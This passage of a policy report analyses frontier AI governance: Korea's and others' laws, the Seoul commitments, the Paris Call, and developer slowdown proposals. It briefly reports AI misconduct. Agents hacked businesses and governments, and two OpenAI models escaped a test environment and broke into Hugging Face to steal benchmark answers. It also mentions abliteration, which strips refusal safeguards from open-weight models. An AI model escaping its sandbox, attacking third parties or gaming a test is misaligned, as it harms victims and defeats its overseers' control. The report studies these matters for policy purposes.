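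Under Article 32, whoever is responsible for a covered model must identify, assess and reduce its risks from training through use. They must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Schwab and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't mention any catastrophic risk, such as weapons uplift or loss of control. A developer could presumably comply with a risk assessment that barely covers either.

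The Act contained no separate channel for reporting serious incidents, but in August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a notice that would add one. A company would have to report an incident within 24 hours of learning about it. From that report, it would have seven days to describe its first response and 15 days to explain the cause, the damage and how it will prevent a repeat. California gives companies 15 days to make the initial report, and requires it within 24 hours only when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

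BSA wants the ministry to hold the notice back until a study group set up in March to look at improving the Act finishes its work. Some of its position is predictable for an industry lobby, but one of its complaints has merit. Under the draft, a company that modifies someone else's model enough to bring it under the law takes on every duty in Article 32, including assessing risks from the original training, which it never saw. The original developer would have none of these duties if its own model fell just short of the threshold. The draft also doesn't define how much modification is enough to bring a model under the law.

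South Korea's penalties are light. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* gives a maximum fine of 30 million won, a little over 20,000 dollars, and three grounds for imposing one: failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and ignoring an order from the ministry. A breach of the safety duty is not on the list, so a developer that neglected its model's risks could expect a fine only after also defying a corrective order. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) describes the same two-step arrangement for high-impact AI. The duties already apply, but the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* reports a grace period of at least a year on investigations and fines, with some exceptions.

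The Act applies to AI systems abroad if they affect Korean users or the Korean market, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a representative in Korea once it passes any of three thresholds. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* lists the thresholds in the draft decree: total revenue of a trillion won (about 750 million dollars), an average of a million daily users in Korea over three months, or ten billion won a year from AI services. IAPP considers these thresholds far too high. They may be for small firms, but OpenAI and Anthropic exceed them many times over on revenue alone. A Chinese developer that gives its model away might not reach any of the three.

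A representative gives the ministry someone to contact, but it gives Korea no power over the training itself. A fine of 20,000 dollars will not worry a company that earns billions. A public order from the government of a rich country with many paying users might, but no one can know how much until the ministry issues one.

The law may also change before anyone enforces it. Members of the National Assembly proposed nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One, from ten lawmakers led by Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Others would loosen the Act, for instance by dropping the labelling duty when AI has only corrected a picture's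 colours.

### Japan: guidance that companies obey

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 mostly encourages research and adoption. It expects companies to cooperate with government policy but has no penalties for those that don't. Schwab and colleagues accordingly find no binding law in Japan that governs general-purpose AI, though they count 25 provisions in guidelines and a national strategy.

The most demanding of these documents is a guideline, updated in June 2026, on how the government buys and uses generative AI. Suppliers must complete check sheets that require testing, and officials verify a system before it goes into use and again after a major update to the model. The language is mandatory throughout, but it binds only developers that want to sell to the government.

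A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of security screening of telecoms suppliers, where the guidance named no company but everyone knew which one it meant. If that is typical, Japan has more influence over developers than the number of its laws suggests. But the pressure works through bidding and long relationships with officials, which Japanese firms are used to. An American developer with a sales office in Tokyo has less reason to guess what a ministry wants, unless it is seeking government contracts.

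### The United Kingdom: expertise without a statute

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government promised to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Two years later, Britain still had no such law. Schwab and colleagues found 44 British provisions at the end of July 2026, more than anywhere outside the EU except Australia, which had 45. The twelve binding provisions are all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Britain is also not among the four countries that the researchers list as having bills to require developers to carry out evaluations.

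The UK's AI Security Institute has expertise but no statutory mandate. It tests what companies choose to submit and cannot make them change a model based on its findings. The institutes in Canada, Japan, Korea and elsewhere have the same limits and less expertise. Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on the results.

British regulators have more power over businesses that rely on AI than over those that develop it. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier models and cyber resilience. The statement is only guidance, but a bank that ignores it can expect its supervisor to ask why. Financial regulators in Israel, Korea and the Emirates have taken similar steps. Regulators can issue such guidance quickly and without new laws, but it covers only licensed firms and works only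 when a failure resembles something they already watch for, such as fraud or an outage.

Until recently, Australia followed the British pattern of many guidelines, with binding rules only in particular sectors. It may soon depart from that pattern. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Australia had begun work on a law to require risk assessments and incident reports.

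### Brazil's long-delayed bill

Brazil has the most complete draft law. Bill 2338 of 2023 would require AI providers to assess the risks of their systems, in some cases before release, and to report serious incidents. Article 42 leaves the reporting deadline to regulators, who have not yet set one. Bills in Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would also place compulsory duties on providers, but only Brazil's would require them to report incidents.

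At the end of July 2026, the bill had been before Congress for more than three years. Other Brazilian institutions had meanwhile made their own rules. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, passed a resolution in 2025 that requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. Courts that fail to do so face corrective orders. Schwab and colleagues found only two other provisions in their sample that set both a deadline and a consequence, and both are EU law. The electoral court has rules on AI-made campaign material. These Brazilian rules bind courts and campaigners but place no duties on the company that trained the model.

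Kenya's bill, dated February 2026, would go further on enforcement by creating a system of accredited auditors and an Artificial Intelligence Commissioner with real powers. It was still in committee in July. Chile's bill has worse prospects. Two Chilean experts told the researchers that they did not expect it to advance in its present form, and that the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported it.

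The most ambitious drafts come mainly from countries with small AI industries, while Japan and Britain prefer voluntary methods. Governments with an industry to protect may be more cautious. But none of the four bills has passed, so the pattern may exist only because ambitious bills are easier to draft than to enact.

### Can states close these gaps on their own?

Schwab and colleagues argue that states can do a good deal before governments agree on which capabilities AI must never have, the step that campaigners for international red lines want first. Most of the gaps they found are missing connections in domestic law. For example, an institute tests models but no law specifies what happens next, or a company assesses its risks and keeps the result to itself. A legislature can fix either gap without consulting anyone abroad.

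Their best example of such a repair comes from a small jurisdiction, the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own data-protection law. In 2023 it restricted certain commercial uses of autonomous systems but had no scheme for checking compliance. In 2026 it added one, under which accredited bodies certify the systems. Korea's draft notice would make a similar repair on a national scale by specifying who receives incident reports and when they are due.

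A government can therefore impose duties to inform without first agreeing a treaty. It can require developers to send it their risk assessments, report serious incidents and say who is responsible for monitoring for them. A country with weak powers of its own could also rely on the EU's, by recording incidents in the EU's categories and passing them to the AI Office, which can demand changes to a model or restrict its sale. But the stronger partner in such an arrangement tends to set the agenda, according to the study.

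Duties to stop are harder. If Britain gave its institute the power to block a model that failed a test, someone would have to decide what counts as failing, which is close to the question the international talks are supposed to settle. Britain could set its own standard, but if ten countries set ten different standards, developers would have good reason to complain, and the strictest countries might get new models late. The institute could also lose some of the goodwill that gets it early access now if it used compulsion. The study doesn't show how large that risk is, because it doesn't cover voluntary cooperation.

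There is also a political objection, which is that worries about investment and innovation seem more likely to have held these governments back than a lack of international agreement, and closing a legal gap would not address those worries. International law did not prevent Brazil from passing its bill during those three years, or Britain from introducing one. Korea did legislate, but then postponed the fines. If a lack of agreement abroad were the obstacle, these governments would have moved faster on the parts that don't need it.

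Disclosure is probably the easiest gap to close. Large developers already write risk assessments to satisfy California and the EU, and sending copies to the South Korean or Brazilian government would take little extra work. This would not change the models, but the officials who have to deal with an accident would at least have read the developer's own account of what could go wrong.

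## What have developers promised to groups of states, and does it bind them?

Where governments have not made laws for frontier developers, they have mostly asked for promises. The G7 countries issued a code of conduct in 2023, and sixteen companies signed safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Developers made two smaller pledges in New Delhi in February 2026, and in November OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed the Paris Call alongside heads of government. None of these texts is a treaty, and no court or regulator can enforce them as they stand. However, lawmakers have since turned part of the Seoul commitments into a legal duty. The texts also differ in how easily outsiders can check whether a company has complied.

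### Seoul: a promise with a deadline

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the summit where companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as well as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI in China. Four more companies joined later, including Nvidia and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, bringing the total to twenty.

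Each company promised to define in advance the threshold at which a severe risk from one of its models would become intolerable. It also promised to check its models against that threshold, plan safeguards to keep the risk below it, and set out what it would do if a model crossed it. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

On paper, this is probably the strongest promise that developers have made to any group of governments. But each company sets its own threshold, and a company that set it high enough would never have to stop. Companies were to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments, but they needed nobody's approval. Governments at the same summit pledged to work on common thresholds but have not agreed on any.

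The promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, worked better. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the first days of that month, just before the summit. xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August. By December 2025 the research group METR, which compares these frameworks, counted twelve companies with one, all of them Seoul signatories. The eight signatories without one in METR's count included IBM, Samsung, Mistral and all three Chinese companies.

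Twelve out of twenty is a mixed result, though the twelve include the leading American developers. A published framework doesn't prove that a company follows it. But the promise had a date and required a public document, so anyone could see which companies had missed the deadline.

### The G7 code and the New Delhi pledges

The G7's code of conduct came out of the Hiroshima Process, which Japan started during its 2023 G7 presidency. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including testing models before release, publishing their known limitations, protecting them from theft and helping users recognise AI-made content. The G7 governments invited developers to follow the code, but developers did not sign it. For more than a year, there was no organised way to find out which developers were following it.

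The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, tried to fix this in February 2025 with a reporting framework. Companies fill in a seven-part questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had reported when the OECD analysed the first round in September 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, and many Japanese firms, including NTT, Fujitsu and SoftBank. Schwab and colleagues' Japanese expert described a habit of treating government guidance as an instruction, and the Japanese turnout fits that description.

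The reports make companies easier to compare because they all answer the same questions. However, nobody checks the answers, and there is no penalty for not reporting. Many of the twenty don't train anything close to a frontier model, so their number is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the code covers.

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, foreign developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam pledged to share anonymised information on how people use AI, so that governments can plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also pledged to test their models better in more languages and cultural settings. The second pledge has some bearing on safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. But neither pledge involves a threshold, a shutdown or a duty to report accidents. The pledges reflect India's choice to put access and development ahead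 of extreme risks.

### Who signed the Paris Call?

President Emmanuel Macron of France held a video session on AI safety with about fifty participants on 9 November 2026, according to Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026). This was the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. The declaration that followed cites the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork. It also cites a G7 meeting on AI at Evian, a UN Security Council session in September and the Call for Control, which Finland and Norway launched that month.

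Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies, five of which (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) had signed in Seoul. The other four are the German image-model maker Black Forest Labs, the Italian developer Domyn, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the British AI video company Synthesia.

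Other lists differ from this one. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but ten companies, adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026) reports that the French presidency's list had grown to twelve states, including Kenya, by 10 November.

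| List | Date | Governments | Companies | Civil-society groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister of Canada | 9 November | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Government.nl | 10 November | 9 | 9 | none listed |
| French presidency, according to Technomedia | 10 November | 12 | 10 | 7 |

Much of the difference comes from timing, because the declaration stayed open to new endorsements. The Canadian page carried a note that the statement was "being updated". Early press reports used the first list. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) both give six countries and ten companies.

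Timing does not explain the disagreement over Japan and the United Kingdom. Technomedia reports that both took part in the meeting but were missing from the French list, even though it was the longest. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for better regulation but did not sign. The Jiji Press report *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) covers her speech and Japan's wish to host an AI summit soon but does not mention a signature. So Japan probably did not sign, despite the Dutch page. The British case is harder to judge because the only evidence is two conflicting lists.

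### Who stayed away?

Macron overstated the result when he wrote after the meeting, in a post that Stanciuc reproduces, that all the participants had made commitments. The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Technomedia also lists xAI as a non-signatory and points out that Google, Meta and xAI had all made commitments in Seoul.

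Fifteen of the twenty Seoul signatories are missing from the Dutch list, including Amazon, Nvidia and every Chinese company. American developers had signed a separate accord at the White House in September, which Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) describes as a "moral" agreement to control themselves, so a general dislike of voluntary promises is unlikely to explain the absences. Google and Meta may have objected to something in the Paris text, or may have preferred to deal with their own government first, but there is little evidence for either explanation.

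OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three companies with the strongest models, signed the declaration, so their promises cover a large part of the frontier even without Google. The declaration covers open-weight models less well, because the best developers of these models are Chinese and none of them signed. Several signatories build image, video or smaller language models. Some duties apply only to "developers of frontier models", a term the declaration does not define, so a company like Synthesia may have promised very little.

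### Common tests and published findings

In the first of the Paris Call's three commitments, governments, researchers and developers agree to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They intend to focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy, including loss of control. National laws in countries without frontier developers rarely mention these dangers, so a shared list of priorities is some progress.

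The signatories left almost everything else for later. The framework is to build on "existing frameworks", which could mean the Hiroshima code, the EU's Code of Practice or a company's own safety framework. It "would be supported" by common technical standards and testing methods, but the signatories assigned nobody to write them and set no deadline. They also "recognize the role" that the International Network, which links national evaluation bodies, can play in making results comparable, but they give it no new task or money.

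The Paris Call also contains no threshold and no promise to set one. Stanciuc notes that there are no shared risk limits. In this respect the Paris Call is weaker than the Seoul commitments, under which each company at least had to name a risk it would not accept. Under the Paris Call, two laboratories could get the same alarming result from the same test and draw opposite conclusions about whether to release their models.

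The promise to publish is more definite. The signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format", and to create a shared repository open to the public. This could be the most useful sentence in the declaration for a government with no evaluation body of its own. Officials in Sierra Leone, for example, could compare models without testing them or relying on each company's choice of benchmark.

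The word "non-sensitive" gives whoever holds the findings wide discretion over what to share. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model helped design a pathogen would itself be dangerous. But a company could also call a result sensitive because it is embarrassing or commercially awkward, and the signatories have not named anyone to review that decision. The repository "could encompass" stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), but a repository that held only benchmarking software would also satisfy that wording.

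The signatories or their officials seem to have added the word "verification" at a late stage. On the Canadian page, they agree on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also list verification. However, none of the three commitments provides for inspections or any other way to check what a signatory reports.

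### Shutdown mechanisms and outside evaluators

The second commitment concerns responsibility and opens with the strictest language in the declaration. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation by third parties, and the sentence does not include the qualifier "where appropriate".

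The standards are only those that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. Outside the EU, few of the governments on any of the lists have such standards for frontier developers, and where there are none, a promise of strict compliance requires nothing of a company. It is also unclear which authority is competent when OpenAI trains a model in Texas and sells it in Canada, because the American government did not sign.

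The word "recognized" could help smaller states. Norway or Kenya, for example, could recognise the EU's Code of Practice or an international standard instead of writing its own technical standard. That would make a vague promise specific with little work. But each government would have to do this itself, and the declaration does not oblige it to.

Governments promise even less on liability, meaning who pays when a model causes harm. They "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but this does not commit them to introducing a bill. The stated aims include both protecting the people affected and giving AI companies legal certainty, which can conflict. For example, a low cap on damages would give companies certainty but leave victims with little compensation.

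Developers of frontier models accept some separate duties, including an unqualified commitment to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The commitment sets no deadline and names no recipient, so a document published months after a model's release might be enough. It also does too little to reward thorough testing, because it covers only "known risks" and a developer that never looked for a danger has nothing to disclose about it.

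Developers attach far more conditions to outside evaluation. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", if the evaluators are "qualified" and independent, and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Together, these conditions let the developer decide whether an evaluation happens, who carries it out and how much access the evaluator gets. Each condition does have a sensible use. Bringing in a weapons laboratory to test every small update would be wasteful, and a developer should not have to hand an unreleased model to anyone who asks. The condition about existing practices is the weakest, because a company that has never admitted outside testers can cite that as its existing practice.

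Technomedia asks whether an independent expert will be able to examine a model before its developer puts it into service. The Paris Call does not guarantee this, which is a little surprising because, according to the Élysée, the next day's meetings at the Peace Forum produced commitments that AI tools for children should be tested beforehand.

Developers make a firmer promise on shutdown, committing to put in place "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". Earlier voluntary texts dealt mainly with models intended for public release, but this one also covers models that a company is still training or uses only internally. The wider scope makes sense now that, as Nichols writes, rogue agents have tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully.

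Nichols also says the companies committed to shut down their systems when things go wrong, which goes further than the declaration does. The declaration requires a company to have a mechanism, but it does not say which events should trigger its use, and it does not let any government order a shutdown. The examples in brackets are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", so a company might argue that limiting a model's internet access is enough. The Seoul commitments do say when to stop, at least in extreme cases, but they do not require companies to build a way to stop a model that is already running.

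The phrase "within their control" is unavoidable, since no company can switch off a copy on somebody else's computer, but it means the clause offers almost no protection once a developer has released a model's weights or a thief has stolen them. The developers mention one part of this problem when they "acknowledge the risk" of people removing safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique that edits an open-weight model so it no longer refuses harmful requests. They want to address that risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight models, but they promise no particular measure.

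Developers "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring for new capabilities, and reporting lines that protect their researchers. They are also "committed to working on" a governance structure with independent oversight, which a company could do for years without finishing the structure.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

The third commitment is to share information, report incidents and set up early warning systems. The signatories call rapid alerts "essential". Such alerts matter because a developer that discovers an agent breaking into a hospital's or ministry's systems may know days before the victim does, and a country without a frontier developer usually has no right to be told.

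They are much more tentative about what they will do about it. They "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, so that everyone classifies incidents in the same way and shares information in good time, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could ...". A government could keep its word by holding one meeting and concluding that a mechanism would not help. South Korea's draft notice, by contrast, would give a company 24 hours to report an incident to a named ministry.

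The range of events is wide, however, covering serious cyber incidents, cases where people lose control of an AI system, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The last group would include near misses, which many reporting laws leave out because nobody has yet died or lost money. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of near misses because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. The information could also pass directly between developers, which may be faster than going through two governments.

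Words such as "serious" and "material" still leave the company to judge what to report. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes a critic of voluntary standards who suggests talking to the families in Tumbler Ridge, the British Columbia town where a mass shooting took place in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier but had not told the police, because it judged that the case did not meet its own standard for doing so. The Paris Call might not have changed that decision. It mainly concerns failures of AI systems, and someone at the company would still have had to decide that the account was a "material" signal.

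The governments make a firm promise on whistleblowing. They "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Whistleblowers must have "reasonable grounds", an ordinary condition that keeps out malicious reports. If a government has not opened such a channel in a year or two, it will plainly have broken its promise.

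The promise is limited by how far each state's law reaches. Canada can protect someone who works in Toronto, but it can do little for an engineer in San Francisco whose contract is under Californian law. EU members have less to add, because a 2019 EU directive already requires confidential channels for reporting many breaches of EU law. The promise would matter most in countries that have no such system and where frontier developers employ research staff, but few countries meet both conditions. Developers do not promise in this clause not to retaliate against whistleblowers.

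### Can a promise without enforcement become binding?

Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA argues the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Nichols likewise finds it unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how well they can work without the United States and China. These criticisms describe the text correctly, since the declaration has no penalties, secretariat or review date. A company that ignored it would face at most some bad publicity, if someone noticed.

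Defenders of voluntary promises can answer that such promises sometimes become law, and the Seoul commitments are their best evidence. In 2024, companies had only promised to write safety frameworks. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The EU's Code of Practice contains a similar requirement. Legislators might have thought of this without Seoul, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before the summit. But a law is easier to pass when most of the companies it covers have already written a framework, and those companies will find it harder to argue that compliance is impossible.

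California and Brussels took that route, using their power to legislate for these companies. The United Kingdom, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, did not, and it still has no law for frontier developers. Promises can even slow legislation if ministers cite them as proof that the problem is under control. It is hard to tell how often this has happened, because governments that prefer voluntary methods usually have other reasons as well.

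A promise can also gain legal force without a new statute. In many countries, a company may be liable for misleading its customers if it publicly claims to follow a safety practice but does not. Courts deciding whether a developer was negligent may also look at what the industry considered reasonable. Both routes work much better with clear promises. A lawyer could use a commitment to have a shutdown mechanism far more easily than a commitment to support evaluation "as appropriate".

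Governments can also write the promises into contracts. The Canadian government is to invest up to 1.6 billion dollars in Cohere, which Nichols calls a Canadian champion, and could make the money conditional on regular outside evaluations and on reporting incidents within a fixed number of days. Any signatory that buys AI for its hospitals or tax offices could ask OpenAI or Anthropic for the same terms, and a supplier that had already signed the Paris Call would find it awkward to refuse. These terms would bind only companies that want the contract, but they require neither a treaty nor the United States' signature.

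Britain seems to prefer a larger forum. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that after the Paris meeting, Britain said it wanted to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027. The United States and China are both members, as are India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, so a G20 text would fill the largest gap in the list of governments. It would also need the consent of two governments that declined to sign the much milder Paris text.

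## How do developers set the norms themselves?

Frontier developers began setting norms before governments asked them to. They decide which dangers to test for, what to publish, when a model is safe enough to release and who gets it first. Once several large companies adopt the same practice, customers, courts and legislators start to treat it as normal. By then, a government that hosts none of these companies may find most of the details settled.

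### From company policy to law

The clearest example is the safety framework, which began as company policy and has since been made compulsory for large developers by California. OpenAI now wants to repeat this process with a wider set of rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls the plan "reverse federalism". American states would pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard, which Congress would then adopt. OpenAI has backed frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. It had already published a blueprint for a federal law in June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

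Lehane also wants "compatible" international standards. A rule that began as company policy could therefore reach Brazil or Kenya after California and the US federal government had adopted it. Brazilian or Kenyan officials could still reject it, but developers would already have built their testing and paperwork around it.

Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and argues that binding law should replace these. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to write that. But the frontier laws OpenAI supports mostly require what leading developers already do, and a company benefits from a standard it already meets. Some bills that OpenAI endorsed in September go further, such as by setting independence requirements for AI auditors.

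Developers also agree on practices among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes technical papers on topics such as testing for biological risks, which helps companies use the same terms and methods. In March 2025 it announced an agreement among its members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members can warn one another without waiting for a government, but they have no similar duty to warn governments such as Japan's or Norway's. All six companies are American, so non-American developers such as Mistral and Cohere may have to accept practices they did not help write.

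A developer that releases a model in stages has to decide which foreign organisations it trusts, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Governments have long made such judgements about arms exports. In the summer of 2026, company chiefs proposed offering access as a reward to countries that follow common rules.

### Company chiefs at the G7 table

Developers set norms themselves at Évian-les-Bains, France, where about a dozen technology executives joined G7 leaders for a working lunch on 17 June. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts this as only the second G7 summit with a formal session for business leaders, after one with internet executives in 2011. According to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), the guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the heads of Mistral and Cohere.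 Five days earlier, the US government had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

The lunch was closed to the press, so accounts of it come from participants and unnamed sources. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that Hassabis called for a "U.S.-led standards body" working closely with other democracies. Amodei also backed a US-led coalition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. His proposed areas for cooperation included access to frontier models, defence against cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and a chip trade that excludes China. Altman proposed an international forum to set testing standards and analyse risks impartially, and told the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine".

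Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada agreed that the United States could lead, according to two sources. President Macron was more concerned with regaining access. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes his efforts to have American developers supply their best models through "trusted partners". The leaders agreed on data sharing, impartial evaluations and common methods for assessing models, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), but nobody made a binding commitment.

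Lehane told reporters afterwards that common standards could be a "pathway" to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". Altman tied access to compliance more explicitly in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". This was an attractive offer for a government that had just lost access, but a country that disliked the rules might have to do without the models. OpenAI also could not guarantee access, since a US export order would override its offer.

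Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, warns in POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) that American firms could become "unassailable" in other countries by "owning the standards and enforcing them". Mensch competes with these firms and has an interest in saying so, but the forum Altman proposed would give them that kind of position if they wrote most of its standards.

OpenAI's position on China also seems to have shifted. In May it supported a US-led global body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). After Évian, Lehane spoke of a forum for "democratic countries". Such a forum can agree on how to test models, but it cannot slow frontier AI development on its own if Chinese developers continue.

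### Three proposals for slowing down

Slowing down had become a serious topic because developers were handing more of their own research to AI. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors, perhaps faster than people can check the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, disclosed that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added in May. Four days later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set out OpenAI's plans. On 28 July, employees of several companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints it in full.

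| Proposal | Who must act first | Condition | Role for states other than the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 4 June | Several leading developers, together | Others at or near the frontier also slow down, and each can verify it | None named, though the developers must be in "multiple countries" |
| Altman and Pachocki, 8 June | Whoever sets up an international organisation, presumably governments | Slowing "when needed", with no trigger given | None named; they could presumably join |
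| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | The US government | None, since the signatories promise no slowdown | None named; they could join an "international effort" |

Anthropic's proposal is the only one in which a company describes what it would do itself. But it says only that Anthropic would "expect" to slow or pause, and only once verification systems exist, which it promises to help develop. Anthropic explains that verification is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment. Any agreement would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides, and Anthropic leaves all three questions open.

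Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, offer less. They want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown so that safety work can keep up. In the same text, they list building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's main goals and expect AI systems to do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* presents the combination as awkward. Altman and Pachocki argue that people will need AI's help to solve the safety problems. That may be true, but OpenAI is still working towards the capability most likely to make a slowdown necessary.

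The staff statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The signatories, who included Amodei and Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The list of signatories copied on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

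OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It was therefore not simply a revolt by employees. Its vagueness probably helped it attract so many signatories. Micah Carroll of OpenAI could imagine an indefinite ban on AI development, while another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping at all.

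Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, came closest to giving other countries a role. He thought that the United States and China would be enough to begin with, and that their commitment would sway others. This is partly reasonable, because those two countries host nearly all the companies that would have to stop. But a pause that limited chips or required inspections would need other states' cooperation from the start, because some make the machines and memory that frontier training depends on, and some will host large data centres for American developers.

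OpenAI's proposals became more specific during the year. In September, Lehane called for shared rules on when development should slow or stop, and offered to start work on industry standards without waiting for government. In late November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

### Could a company simply stop?

Axios describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers can each slow down or race. If one slows down, the other can take the lead by racing, and if one races, the other falls behind unless it races too. Each therefore does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, even though they would rather both slow down.

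Anthropic's promise to slow down once it knows others have done so fits what game theorists call an assurance game, in which a company prefers a joint pause to an unfair lead. Reliable verification may be enough to solve that game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would gain by breaking the agreement even with verification, so somebody must also punish violations. Anthropic warns that whoever secretly continued during a pause could "inherit the lead". An agreement should therefore include penalties, which all three proposals lack.

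Critics answer that companies afraid of their own work could simply stop doing it. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists this among the objections to the staff statement and describes them all as having merit. Anthropic accepts that a single developer could pause immediately, but argues that this would only change who is in front.

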